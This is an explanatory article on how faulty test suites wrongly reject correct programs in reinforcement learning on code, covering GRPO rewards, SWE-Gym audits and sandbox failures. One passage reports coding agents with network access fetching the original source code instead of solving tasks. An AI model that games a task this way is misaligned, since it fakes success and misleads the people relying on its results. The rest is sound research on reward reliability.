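# When Tests Reject Correct Programs: False Negatives as Reward Noise in Reinforcement Learning on Code

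## How test suites become rewards, and what counts as a false negative

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by using an automatic check, such as a run of tests, to decide whether each of the model's attempts earns a reward. Older methods used human ratings or a second model trained to predict them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in such checks, traces the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and credits DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with popularizing the approach.

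The check is usually called a verifier. In mathematics, a verifier typically compares the model's final answer with an answer key. In programming, it runs the model's code against a test suite, and "verifier" covers the tests, the program that compares outputs, and any time limits. *SWE-RM* (2025) lists Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 among the models trained with test-based rewards, and identifies noisy test suites as a limitation of the method.

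A test suite can accept faulty code, or it can reject code that does everything the task asked for. The second error is a false negative. A human programmer who runs into one can read the failure message, see that the test is unreasonable and change it. In RLVR, the rejection goes straight into the training calculation without anyone reading the message, and it can make the model less likely to write similar correct programs.

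### From a test run to an update

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of training in four steps. The model reads a task statement and writes several programs for it. The verifier runs each program and returns a reward. The training algorithm rescales these rewards by comparing them with one another. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that programs with above-average rewards become more probable and the rest less probable. Each program is called a sample (some papers write "rollout"), and the samples for one task in one round form a group.

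The reward is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails. A designer can instead use the fraction of tests passed as the reward, which gives a nearly working program partial credit. Rad and colleagues, like Gupta and Joshi, analyse only the 0-or-1 version.

For the comparison within the group, many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the group's average reward as the yardstick. The score of sample i is its advantage:

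A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)

Here r_i is the reward of sample i, G is the number of samples in the group, std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The formula subtracts the group's average reward from a program's reward, then divides by how widely the group's rewards spread. If two of eight programs pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the advantage depends entirely on how a completion compares with others for the same prompt, which is why GRPO runs often draw many more samples per prompt than other methods do.

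Each program gets a single score. In the version of GRPO that rewards only the outcome, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the advantage of the whole output to every token in it (tokens are the word fragments that make up the model's text). Training therefore penalizes the sound parts of a rejected program as much as the line that failed the test.

The other concerns groups in which all rewards are equal. If all eight programs fail, or all eight pass, then every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that task in that step. Only a group with mixed rewards produces a gradient, which gives the direction in which to move the parameters. Some variants of GRPO change parts of this method. Dr. GRPO, for instance, omits the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO filters out groups with equal rewards.

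### Contest problems and repository tasks

Training tasks for code come mainly in two forms. A contest problem, the kind used in programming competitions, describes a computation and the format of its input and output. Each test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should print. The verifier runs the program on the input and compares its output with the expected one. The program can use any function names and any algorithm that is fast enough.

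A repository task asks for a change to an existing software project. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for such tasks. It started with about 93,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, and kept those that the project had merged, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), and that edited the project's test files. In each of these, the edits to test files become the hidden tests, and the remaining edits become the reference fix, also called the gold patch. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the change, but not the tests or the fix.

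Running the hidden tests before and after the reference fix sorts them into two lists. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, so they check whether a patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times, so they check that a patch hasn't broken existing behaviour. A patch counts as a solution only if every test on both lists passes, and Jimenez and colleagues treat a test that is missing from the results as a failure. Their median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test. The only check on the new behaviour is therefore often a single test, written by a developer with one particular fix in mind.

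SWE-bench is used to evaluate models. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used much the same procedure to build SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 training tasks from 11 other Python projects. More is now known about SWE-Gym than about any other training set, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined its tests one assertion at a time in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*

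Zhang and colleagues note that a contest statement fully specifies which outputs are correct. An issue, however, is written by and for people who already know the project, so it may report a crash without saying which error the program should raise instead.

### What the admission check proves

Nobody reads thousands of mined tasks closely before training on them, so collections rely on an automatic admission check, which varies little between them. Jimenez and colleagues install the old code, add the hidden tests, run them, apply the reference fix and run them again. A task enters the collection if at least one test goes from failing to passing and nothing breaks along the way. Pan and colleagues reuse that script and require the reference fix to pass more tests than the original code. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which extends the approach to more programming languages, adds a third run on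 the old code without the new tests and tracks tests that were skipped or did not appear.

All these checks examine the same two programs, the original code and the reference fix. They show that the original code does not earn the reward and the fix does, so the reward is attainable and the tests respond to something the fix changed. They don't show how the tests treat other programs. For example, a test that compared the edited file with the reference fix character by character would fail on the old code and pass on the fix. The task would be admitted, but the test would reject practically every correct solution a model could write. Real tests are far less extreme, but the admission check cannot distinguish them from this one. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) concede that their own automated pipeline, which validates each verifier this way, guarantees that the tests run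 and have some discriminating power, but does not by itself guarantee that they match the instruction.

Some builders add safeguards. Jimenez and colleagues discard tasks whose tests, when run on the old code, fail with errors that point to a missing name. Such errors suggest that the tests call a function introduced by the reference fix, whose name a model could only guess. The filter doesn't catch other arbitrary details. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) reports that human software engineers went further for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, by removing underspecified issues and overly restrictive tests. *TDD-Bench Verified* (2024) explains that a test was "too specific" if it would reject some valid new code. Both safeguards were applied to an evaluation set. According to Zhang and colleagues, training sets receive coarser checks.

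### Correct according to what?

Identifying a correct program that a test rejects requires a standard of correctness other than the test. Zhang and colleagues count a patch as correct if it resolves the problem as the statement describes it and breaks no existing behaviour. The statement is the text that the model saw, and the repository also counts as part of what the model was given. If a project names all its functions in one style, a model can learn this by reading the code, so it is fair for a test to require that style.

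One of their cases shows what counts as a false negative. An issue in pandas, a Python library for data analysis, is a request to deprecate a certain way of calling the function read_json. A deprecation normally comes with a warning to users, but the issue doesn't specify the wording. The hidden test requires the project's own sentence, which begins "Passing literal json to 'read_json' is deprecated". A model that adds a clear warning in other words has fulfilled the request but gets a reward of 0.

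That test is a fair regression test for pandas, meaning that it protects existing behaviour against accidental damage. The developers chose a sentence, and they may well want to know if a later change garbles it. The test fails as a reward label because it separates patches by information that the model never had. The quality of a project's tests, in the ordinary sense, is therefore a poor guide to their quality as rewards.

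*The Verification Horizon* uses a different standard. It defines a faithful reward by the true intent behind the task, which may rest on offline discussions, a project's history or what its maintainers expect, and which the written instruction can fail to capture fully. By that standard, the pandas test might be right and the issue deficient. Gupta and Joshi argue more generally that the reward a designer intends is already a choice. For training, the written statement seems to be the better standard because it is all the model can act on. Rewarding a model for satisfying unstated wishes rewards luck or memory of the original project's code. Under the statement standard, a contest program that needs three seconds is wrong if the problem statement sets a two-second limit, even if its logic is sound, but it may be correct if the limit exists only in the test harness.

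Applying the standard still requires judgement. One issue in MONAI, a medical imaging library, is about a conversion function that adds a dimension to zero-dimensional arrays. The issue includes the underlying cause and an example with a plain integer. The hidden test also uses an integer, so it rejects a patch that fixes the problem only for arrays. Zhang and colleagues had two language models assess the case, and they disagreed. One judged that the issue was only about arrays, while the other judged that naming the cause and showing it on an integer amounted to asking for integers to work. Both readings are defensible, and any count of false negatives will contain some cases like this one.

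### Four outcomes and two rates

With correctness fixed by the statement, every graded program falls into one of four cells.

| | Tests pass, reward 1 | Tests fail, reward 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Program correct by the statement | True positive (share 1 − ρ_FN) | False negative (share ρ_FN) |
| Program wrong by the statement | False positive (share ρ_FP) | True negative (share 1 − ρ_FP) |

ρ_FN is the probability that a correct program gets reward 0, and ρ_FP is the probability that a wrong program gets reward 1. Suppose that 40 of 100 programs are correct, and that the tests reject 10 of the correct programs and accept 6 of the 60 wrong ones. Then ρ_FN is 10/40, or 0.25, and ρ_FP is 6/60, or 0.10. ρ_FN is easy to confuse with the share of rejected programs that are correct, which here is 10/64, or about 16%. It also differs from the share of tasks that contain a faulty test, which audits of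 training sets tend to report.

A single number combines the two rates:

J = 1 − ρ_FN − ρ_FP

Statisticians call this Youden's index. J is the average reward for correct programs minus the average reward for wrong ones. In the example, these averages are 0.75 and 0.10, so J is 0.65. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0, a wrong program is as likely to earn the reward as a correct one, so the verdicts carry no information. Below zero, a wrong program is more likely to earn it. Rad and colleagues show that, under their assumptions about the errors, the sign of J determines whether training improves the model or ruins it.

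Because a program must pass every test, adding a test to a suite can only shrink the set of programs it accepts. For a given collection of programs, adding tests can therefore lower ρ_FP but not raise it, and can raise ρ_FN but not lower it.

### Random and systematic errors

Two verifiers with the same ρ_FN can affect training very differently, depending on whether their errors are random or systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines these terms by comparing the verifier in use with a hypothetical one that is always right. An error is random if, given the correct verdict, it doesn't depend on the task or the program, and systematic if it follows from properties of either. For example, in one experiment on arithmetic, the verifier gave 0 to correct answers whenever they contained a common piece of formula markup.

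The difference between random and systematic errors matters because the model changes during training. Random errors don't depend on how the model writes its programs, so their rates stay the same as it learns. But if the tests systematically reject one way of writing a correct answer and accept another, the rewards push the model towards the accepted way, and ρ_FN falls even though the verifier hasn't changed. A measured ρ_FN therefore describes a test suite together with the programs a particular model writes at a particular point in training.

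Test suites tend to err systematically because they normally return the same verdict each time they run on the same program. The pandas test, for example, will reject a differently worded warning every time. Flaky tests are the exception because their results vary from run to run, but even they may fail some programs more often than others.

An average rate does not show how false negatives are distributed. Suppose that ρ_FN is 0.2 across a training set in which every task yields equally many correct programs. The tests might reject a random fifth of the correct programs on every task. They might instead reject every correct program on a fifth of the tasks and none on the rest. Or they might reject correct programs written in one particular style, which make up a fifth of the correct programs across the training set. On tasks where the tests reject every correct program, the model cannot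 earn a reward by writing a correct one, and if wrong programs fail as well, all rewards are zero and the group provides no gradient. Where the tests reject only one style, the groups do provide a gradient, and part of it trains the model to abandon that style.

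## Why correct programs fail their tests

The effect of a wrong rejection on training depends on whether the same program would fail again on the next run, and on whether the model could have avoided the rejection by writing the program differently. Both depend on the cause, which is usually a faulty stored answer, input or limit in contest problems, and something missing from the problem statement in repository tasks. The machines that run the tests also introduce errors in both kinds of task.

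### Contest problems

A test that compares a program's output with a single stored answer can reject a correct program when the problem has several valid answers. Suppose the task is to print any two positions in a list whose numbers add up to a target. For the list 1, 4, 2, 3 and the target 5, "1 2" and "3 4" are both right. If the stored answer is "1 2" and the test compares text, a program that searches from the end of the list prints "3 4" and fails. Platforms such as Codeforces handle these problems with a special judge, a small program that checks whether an output is valid. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) excludes every problem that needs a special judge, because a single reference output is inadequate for testing it. Special judges can also be too strict. When a language model wrote them for *CodeContests+* (2025), most of the errors were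 on problems with several valid answers, and the judges rejected right answers more often than they accepted wrong ones. *CodeHacker* (2026) uses a model to attack special judges, and the flaws it looks for include overly rigid comparison with the standard output.

Even when a problem has only one valid answer, programs can print it in different forms. Python prints the sum of 0.1 and 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, whereas a C++ program prints 0.3 by default. If the stored answer came from the C++ program, an exact text comparison fails the Python program, even if the problem statement allows an error of one in a million. An exact comparison can also fail a program for printing a stray space at the end of a line, or a list in a different order when the statement permits any order. A judge can ignore extra whitespace and compare numbers within a tolerance, but somebody has to choose the right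 comparison for each problem.

The stored answers normally come from a reference program, so a bug in that program can make those answers wrong. Suppose the task is to add up a list of numbers, each as large as a billion. A reference program that keeps the total in a signed 32-bit integer cannot hold anything above 2,147,483,647. For three numbers of a billion each, its total wraps around to −1,294,967,296, and a correct program that prints 3,000,000,000 fails. Small handmade tests would not expose the bug, but large generated inputs do. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) generated new tests for a corpus of 12,275 contest problems. If a supposedly correct human solution fails a new test, the test may be invalid, the solution may be wrong, or the problem may be unsuitable. Faced with this ambiguity, they kept only tests on which the human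 solutions agreed about the output.

Generated inputs can also violate the problem statement's constraints. Suppose the statement guarantees a sorted list, and a program uses binary search, which works only on sorted data. If the generator produces an unsorted list, a reference program that reads every element still finds the target, but the binary search misses it. The test then rejects a program that is correct on every input the statement allows.

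Time limits are harder to judge. Suppose the problem statement allows two seconds and a program needs 1.5 seconds on the contest's own machine. On a training machine half as fast, it needs three seconds and fails. This failure is a false negative, because the program met the limit on the hardware for which the organizers set it. But a Python program that takes ten seconds where C++ takes half a second is wrong if the two-second limit comes from the statement and not just from the harness, even if no Python program could be fast enough.

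### Repository tasks

One of SWE-Gym's tasks, iterative/dvc-3490, comes from DVC, a version-control tool for data. Zhang and colleagues found that the task's hidden test relies on a private method and a private flag, neither of which appears in the issue. Private names, which Python programmers usually mark with a leading underscore, are meant for internal use, and DVC's users never see them. A patch could therefore fix the reported problem, behave identically for every user, and still fail because it keeps the same information under another name or needs no flag.

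Public names cause the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes the case of pylint-4551, in which a user complained that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, ignored Python's type hints. The user wanted the diagram to show "a : String" for a parameter declared as a string. The reference fix added a helper function, `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. A patch that puts the same logic into an existing function can produce the right diagram, but Python stops at the import line with an error and runs none of the tests in the file. The task is in SWE-bench Verified, so it passed both SWE-bench's filter for missing names and the human screening.

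Other tests require an exact message. In scikit-learn-14520, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses as its example, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a method ignores its `copy` argument. An obvious fix is to make the method obey the argument. The hidden test instead requires a deprecation warning that begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22". The maintainers chose that wording in the pull request discussion, which the model cannot see. *The Verification Horizon* describes a variant in which the expected output contains a typo, so a correctly spelled message fails.

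The scikit-learn test also depends on the maintainers' arbitrary choice to retire the argument rather than make it work. A model that guessed this choice would still have to guess the wording, so the test can reject a patch for either reason. Some tests also check how the code reaches its result, by replacing a component with a stand-in, called a mock, and checking which calls the new code makes to it. A patch that gets the same result through a different call fails.

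Finally, a test may cover behaviour that isn't described in the issue. The task sympy-18199 describes a bug in `nthroot_mod`, a function in the algebra library SymPy that solves xⁿ = a mod p. The function omits the solution zero when a is divisible by p. A patch that adds the missing zero fixes everything in the task description, but the original pull request resolved three issues, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI observed that models often implemented the described fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

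Most of these failures come from faulty fail-to-pass tests, but the tests for existing behaviour can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found three tasks in which pass-to-pass tests require the old behaviour that the patch is supposed to change. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, warns that a model may reorganize code in a conceptually sound way and still fail because it renamed a method or returned a different data structure. This case is less clear-cut. The patch deserves to fail if other projects call the renamed method, because it breaks their code, but the rejection is harder to defend if only the tests depend on the old name.

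These tests are so particular because developers write them to check a solution they have already found. Somebody files an issue before anyone knows the solution, a developer finds one, and the tests in the pull request check that one. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these are usually regression tests, since the developer writes them with the fix in hand, and that the earlier issue often contains less than the tests require. The developer has no reason to consider other solutions, because the repository contains only one to protect. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* adds that issues and pull requests served human collaboration, often with long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. A human contributor who chose the wrong name would hear about it in review and change it.

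When a test checks functionality that the problem statement doesn't mention, the choice of which to blame is somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI first called these "wide tests", then renamed the category "underspecified prompts" in its later audit. Both labels fit, because the defect is a mismatch between the test and the statement. A developer of training tasks could fix it by deleting the assertion or by adding the missing requirement to the statement.

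### The machinery that runs the tests

A correct program may also fail a reasonable test because of the environment. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail depending on the operating system or Python version. When Zhang and colleagues prepared the 642 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, for their own evaluation, four reference fixes failed in their harness. These are unusually clear false negatives, because the developers wrote the tests for those fixes.

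Flaky tests reject a correct program on some runs and accept it on others. A test might start a background job, wait a tenth of a second and then look for the result. A correct program usually finishes in time, but occasionally the operating system gives the processor to something else and the test fails. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research in which flaky tests account for 2–16% of test failures in large software projects. That is a share of failures in ordinary development, so it isn't an estimate of ρ_FN.

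*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) provides a more direct measurement for training tasks. Its training method depends on repeatable test results, and it applies a filter with three reruns to the candidate pool of SWE-Gym, discarding 6.8% of the pool as inconsistent. The filter will miss many mildly flaky tests. A test that fails one run in ten, independently each time, still has a 0.73 probability of giving the same result three times in a row. Small failure rates also add up, because a patch must pass every test. The median SWE-bench task has 52 tests. If each failed spuriously once in a thousand runs, independently of the others, a correct patch would fail about 5% of the time.

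Some tests need the network, to download a package or query a remote service. Training sandboxes often block it to keep the model from cheating. In 60 trials on SWE-bench Pro with the network open, Liu and colleagues found seven in which the agent fetched source code instead of solving the task. They therefore block all outbound traffic, which makes the reference fixes for a few tasks fail. After removing those tasks and a few with unrelated defects, they were left with 483 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Blocking the network thus creates false negatives on any task that needs it, unless the developers remove the task or supply a substitute for the network. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* uses a local mirror of the package server and replays recorded web responses.

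Chambon and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of an overloaded sandbox. They trained models to write fast programs, so they had to time them accurately. At first they ran the programs on the training workers, which were also generating text and coordinating samples. When they timed unchanged programs again on the same tests, a program's position on a fixed leaderboard of human solutions moved by 41.2 percentage points on average. They also used 36,660 pairs of measurements to try to predict times on an isolated service from times on the training workers, but the fitted relationships did worse than guessing the average. They moved the tests to a separate cluster.

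Their reward depended on speed, so the 41.2 points cannot be converted into a rate of wrong rejections under an ordinary time limit. With an ordinary limit, the risk depends on how close correct programs come to it. On the original contest tests, 99% of the runs in their training data finished within 0.46 seconds, so only a severe slowdown would push them past a limit of several seconds. On the larger tests they added to separate fast programs from slow ones, 99% finished within 3.7 seconds, so a slow machine could more easily push a correct program past such a limit.

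Sometimes the sandbox fails before the model has done anything useful. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) records a run that ended after six seconds because the account had exceeded its processor quota. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analyzes Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and excludes roughly 27% of the trials because of crashes, setup timeouts and similar infrastructure failures. A run that produces no program isn't strictly a false negative, but if the training software records it as a 0, that 0 is still included in the group average.

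Limits on the agent's working time can also cause false negatives, because a correct patch may already exist when time runs out. In the Terminal-Bench analysis, 11.8% of the timed-out runs that were graded passed their tests. A rule that gives every timed-out run a 0 would reject all of these passing runs. Liu and colleagues deliberately adopt a similar rule. They give no reward to a run that exhausts its budget of turns or tokens, breaks the required format or ends without an explicit submission, whatever the state of the code. Some of these rejections will be false negatives if judged by the task statement alone. They accept these errors because, without the rule, training rewarded malformed behaviour that the agent software had silently corrected, and training eventually collapsed.

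### Which errors recur, and which a model can avoid

The table sorts the causes by two properties. An error recurs if the same program would fail again the next time the task comes up, and is redrawn if the next run could turn out differently. The last column lists changes to the program that would avoid the rejection, including changes nobody would want a model to learn.

| Cause | Same program, next run | Could a different program pass? |
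|---|---|---|
| One stored answer among several valid ones | Recurs | Sometimes, by choosing answers as the reference program does |
| Whitespace, ordering or number format | Recurs | Yes, usually with a small change |
| Wrong stored answer | Recurs | Only by reproducing the reference program's mistake |
| Input outside the stated constraints | Recurs | Often, by handling cases that the statement rules out |
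| Time limit too tight for the language or machine | Recurs well above the limit, redrawn near it | Yes, if a fast enough program exists |
| Unnamed helper or interface, or exact message | Recurs | Only by guessing or remembering the original |
| Arbitrary design choice | Recurs | Yes, if the model happens to make the same choice |
| Behaviour beyond the issue | Recurs | Yes, by doing more than the statement requires |
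| Flaky test | Redrawn | Rarely, unless the program affects the timing |
| Blocked network | Recurs | Rarely |
| Overloaded sandbox | Redrawn | Partly, by running faster |
| Sandbox crash or exhausted quota | Redrawn | Rarely |

Whether a model can avoid a false rejection depends on the model as well as the test. The tests for django-14725, a task from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task statement does not explicitly call for. A model without knowledge of the original change would have to guess the name. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while working on the task, recalled from Django's release notes that the parameter was added around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 could therefore avoid the rejection, but only because it remembered the project's later history.

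Errors that are redrawn on each run need not be random in Egashira and colleagues' sense, which requires that the error not depend on the task or the program. A flaky test makes correct programs for its task fail more often than correct programs for other tasks. An overloaded machine pushes slow programs past the time limit more often than fast ones, which gives the model some incentive to write fast code even where the problem statement doesn't require it.

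Errors that are redrawn each time training returns to a task can also affect several samples at once. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which deliberately adds noise to reinforcement learning on code, redraws its errors this way in four patterns. At one extreme, each test result for each sample has its own chance of being wrong, and at the other, the noise corrupts either all the results or none. An occasional flaky test resembles the first extreme, and a crash that takes down every sandbox in a group is closer to the other extreme. The test in dvc-3490 fits neither, because it will reject the same patch every time training returns to the task.

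## Finding wrong rejections in a training set, and how common they are

An over-specified test looks like any other test. Proving that it rejects correct programs requires writing a correct program that fails it. The admission check never does this, because it runs only the original code and the reference fix. To find such programs, Zhang and colleagues' audit of SWE-Gym used language models to look for suspicious tests, write alternative fixes and run the hidden tests on them.

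### The SWE-Gym audit, step by step

After removing duplicates and unusable tasks, Zhang and colleagues had 2,265 of SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks left. They ran the reference fix and an empty patch offline, and dropped tasks whose reference fix failed, whose tests needed the network, or whose fail-to-pass tests were flaky. They also dropped tasks that had empty or misleading statements or whose pull request human annotators had labelled defective. The models then judged the tests of 2,001 tasks. Because of these screens, the audit mainly counts tests that require something the model solving the task could not have known, and it is a poor measure of blocked networks, flaky tests and other infrastructure failures.

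Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each rated every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests, using their own coding agents. An assertion is a single check, such as a comparison or a required error. The models received the task statement, the test code, the reference fix (marked as one possible solution) and the relevant parts of the repository. They were also told whether each name that the issue doesn't mention already existed in the code, but not how often any model had solved the task. Each model scored the task 0 if no assertion could reject a correct patch, 1 if it was unsure, and 2 or more if it could name a reasonable patch that an assertion would reject.

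When both models scored a task 0, it counted as clear and no further checks ran. When both scored it 2 or higher, each model's agent wrote a witness, a patch that follows the task statement but differs from the reference fix in the suspicious detail. The agent then ran the hidden tests on its witness in the task's own container.

One example is the task getmoto/moto-5137, from Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. The issue is a request for `list_accounts_for_parent` to return its results in pages. One hidden test also requires this of `list_organizational_units_for_parent`, which is not mentioned in the issue. Both models' witnesses added paging only to the function in the issue, so both failed that test.

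For the remaining 374 tasks, mostly ones where the two ratings differed or were uncertain, each model reviewed the other's witness along with its test results, and the two models debated once. This cleared 171 of the tasks.

A task counts as flawed if a suspicious assertion rejects a witness that the model that wrote it rated as a reasonable reading of the statement. Running the tests shows whether they reject the witness, but whether it should have passed still depends on a model's judgment. A sloppy witness could fail for an unrelated reason, but 98.3% of witnesses passed every pass-to-pass test, and 92.1% passed every fail-to-pass test that contained no suspicious assertion. Most witnesses therefore differ little from an accepted fix except in the disputed detail.

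### More than half of the judged tasks

Zhang and colleagues found 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks (55%) flawed. About half of these verdicts involve behaviour that the issue does not ask for, as in the moto task. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appear in about a fifth. The shares overlap because a task can be flawed for several reasons.

Flaws are most common in the tasks that the model fails every time. To measure difficulty, Zhang and colleagues drew eight samples per task from Qwen3.5-9B, the model they were going to train. Of the 512 original tasks in their training sample, the model never solved 77 and solved the other 435 in one to seven of the eight attempts. They count 57 of the 77 as flawed (74%), compared with 85 of the 435 (20%).

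Those two percentages use a narrower definition than the 55%, because they leave out flawed tasks that were later repaired with a clearer statement. With those tasks included, the shares are 83% and 28%. Never-solved tasks make up 15% of the training sample but 54% of the pool it came from, which is one reason why only 28% of the sample is flawed under the narrower definition.

Never-solved tasks are flawed more often than sometimes-solved ones even when tasks are grouped by number of tests. Among tasks with a single fail-to-pass test, 62% of the never-solved ones are flawed, against 12% of the sometimes-solved ones. Among tasks with four or more, the shares are 83% and 32%. Without this grouping, the gap could arise even if neither difficulty nor flaws caused the other, because a task with many tests is harder to pass and also has more assertions that might be faulty.

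Zhang and colleagues gave the never-solved tasks in the pool 16 further samples with a larger budget. Among tasks that still went unsolved, 79% were flawed, compared with 34% of those that the model now solved at least once. The extra attempts filtered out tasks that were merely hard, leaving a higher proportion with bad tests. A pass rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a task is difficult, at least in this collection. There is also some direct evidence that the tests caused the failures. When the auditors added the missing requirement to the statement, the model's passes rose by 2.1 out of eight on average, while they did not change on untouched tasks.

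### How far to trust the verdicts

The two models agreed fairly well about which tasks had a suspicious assertion. Their Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80, and 0.71 on the tasks in the training sample. Both models upheld 963 of the 1,091 verdicts, and in 810 of those the two witnesses failed the same test. The remaining 128 verdicts are contested, meaning that only one model upheld each.

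MONAI-2454, the task about converting zero-dimensional arrays, is one of the contested cases. A patch that handles arrays but not integers fails the tests, so the disagreement is only about whether the issue also covers integers, and running more patches would not resolve it. The task still counts towards the 1,091, and the auditors removed it after trying to repair its statement.

Contested verdicts affect the estimate for sometimes-solved tasks proportionally more than the one for never-solved tasks. If only verdicts upheld by both models count, the share of flawed tasks falls from 20% to 13% among sometimes-solved tasks, a drop of about a third, and from 74% to 68% among never-solved tasks.

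A blind check by humans supports this. Two of the paper's authors each labelled 75 assertions without AI help and without knowing the verdicts. They judged whether the statement or the repository determined what each assertion checks, or left it open. Of the 45 assertions that the audit had flagged, both annotators judged 33 open. These included all eight from never-solved tasks, but only 25 of the 37 (68%) from sometimes-solved tasks. The other 30 assertions, included for comparison, were those that the model's failed patches most often violated in tasks the audit had kept. One annotator judged three of these open and the other judged one open.

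A confirmation rate of 68% would lower the 20% figure to about 13%, the same as the share upheld by both models. This correction is rough because the annotators saw one assertion per task, and a task may have another faulty one. The annotators had also written the study, though they worked blind, and eight never-solved tasks is a small number. Still, the finding about never-solved tasks looks solid, while the 20% is probably somewhat high.

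The audit seems to miss few of the faults it checks for. Zhang and colleagues chose 79 cleared tasks at random and put them through witnesses and debate anyway. One task received a verdict from both models, and another received a contested verdict. The audit may miss more faulty pass-to-pass tests, because the models examined such a test only when it rejected a patch that had passed all the fail-to-pass tests.

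All this cost at least $1.30 per task in model fees, or about $2,900 for the 2,265 tasks, not counting the runs of GPT's coding agent.

### Cheaper detectors

The detector that takes the least extra work is the pass rate, which training already produces. Dropping every never-solved task from the 512 would remove 57 of the 142 flawed tasks, plus 20 the audit does not count as flawed. It would leave the 85 flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves, and those are the ones whose mixed rewards contribute to the gradient.

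A single reading by one model appears to do much better. Claude's initial rating matched the final verdict on 91% of the 2,001 tasks, and GPT's on 95%. These figures overstate the method's accuracy because the ratings helped produce the verdicts. For instance, whenever both models scored a task 0, that rating became the verdict without any test. A fairer trial would compare one model's ratings with verdicts it did not help produce. Zhang and colleagues also note that nobody has tested whether a training set cleaned in this way is good enough for reinforcement learning.

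*The Verification Horizon* compares a model's judgments with human labels. Its judge is an agent that explores the repository, runs commands and reads the tests, then decides whether the instruction is clear enough to work from and whether the tests match it. The developers took a majority vote over several runs and tried different models and prompts. Clarity was easier to judge than the match between instruction and tests. The best version judged the match with a precision of 76%, meaning the human annotators agreed with 76% of its positive labels, and a recall of 87%, meaning it reproduced 87% of theirs. That version was given worked examples and the reference fix. Without either, the same model with the same number of votes reached 73% precision and 77% recall.

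With one in four positive labels wrong, the judge is accurate enough for sorting a very large collection, where losing some good tasks is acceptable, but not for deciding about an individual test. It also labels the task as a whole, so it can support dropping a task but does not identify the assertion to fix.

*The Verification Horizon* found the same pattern across difficulty levels as the SWE-Gym audit, using tasks from another collection, SWE-rebench. It sorted the tasks by the pass rate of an internal Qwen model, and the judge labeled a much larger share of the never-solved tasks as low-quality than of the rest. The two results rest on different tasks, models and judges, so the pattern is unlikely to be peculiar to SWE-Gym. But "low quality" is a broader label than "rejects correct programs" and includes instructions too vague for anyone to follow.

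In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) had two human annotators compare the issue with the pull request for all 2,438 SWE-Gym tasks. The annotators agreed closely (κ = 0.91) and found 1,080 tasks (44.3%) misaligned. In 428 tasks the pull request did more than the issue asked, in 387 the tests required an exact string or number that the issue doesn't give, and in 341 a later discussion added to the issue or changed it. In another 150 the pull request was defective, and in 109 it finished an earlier partial fix. Some tasks belong to several of these groups.

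These labels only partly overlap with false negatives. A pull request that finishes an earlier fix can be flagged because it leaves the model less work to do, but that need not cause any rejection. Wang and colleagues do not flag dask-6862, where the difference is an interface name, because the meaning of the request is preserved. A correct patch that uses another name can still fail such a test.

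Zhang and colleagues compared their verdicts with the three largest groups of human labels on the 1,875 tasks that had both. Their audit had found flaws in 82% of the 726 tasks in those groups and in 37% of the 1,149 others. By these numbers, a developer who relied on the human labels would catch a little under 60% of the tasks that the audit found flawed. The labels still reproduce the contrast in difficulty, marking 61% of the never-solved tasks and 21% of the sometimes-solved ones in the pool from which the training sample was drawn.

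Task-level labels also depend heavily on the question they are meant to answer. SPICE is an automated pipeline that applies the quality criteria of SWE-bench Verified. Of 644 SWE-Gym tasks that both projects cover, SPICE flags 143 and Wang and colleagues flag 281, with 78 in common. If the two sets of flags were independent, about 62 tasks would be in both.

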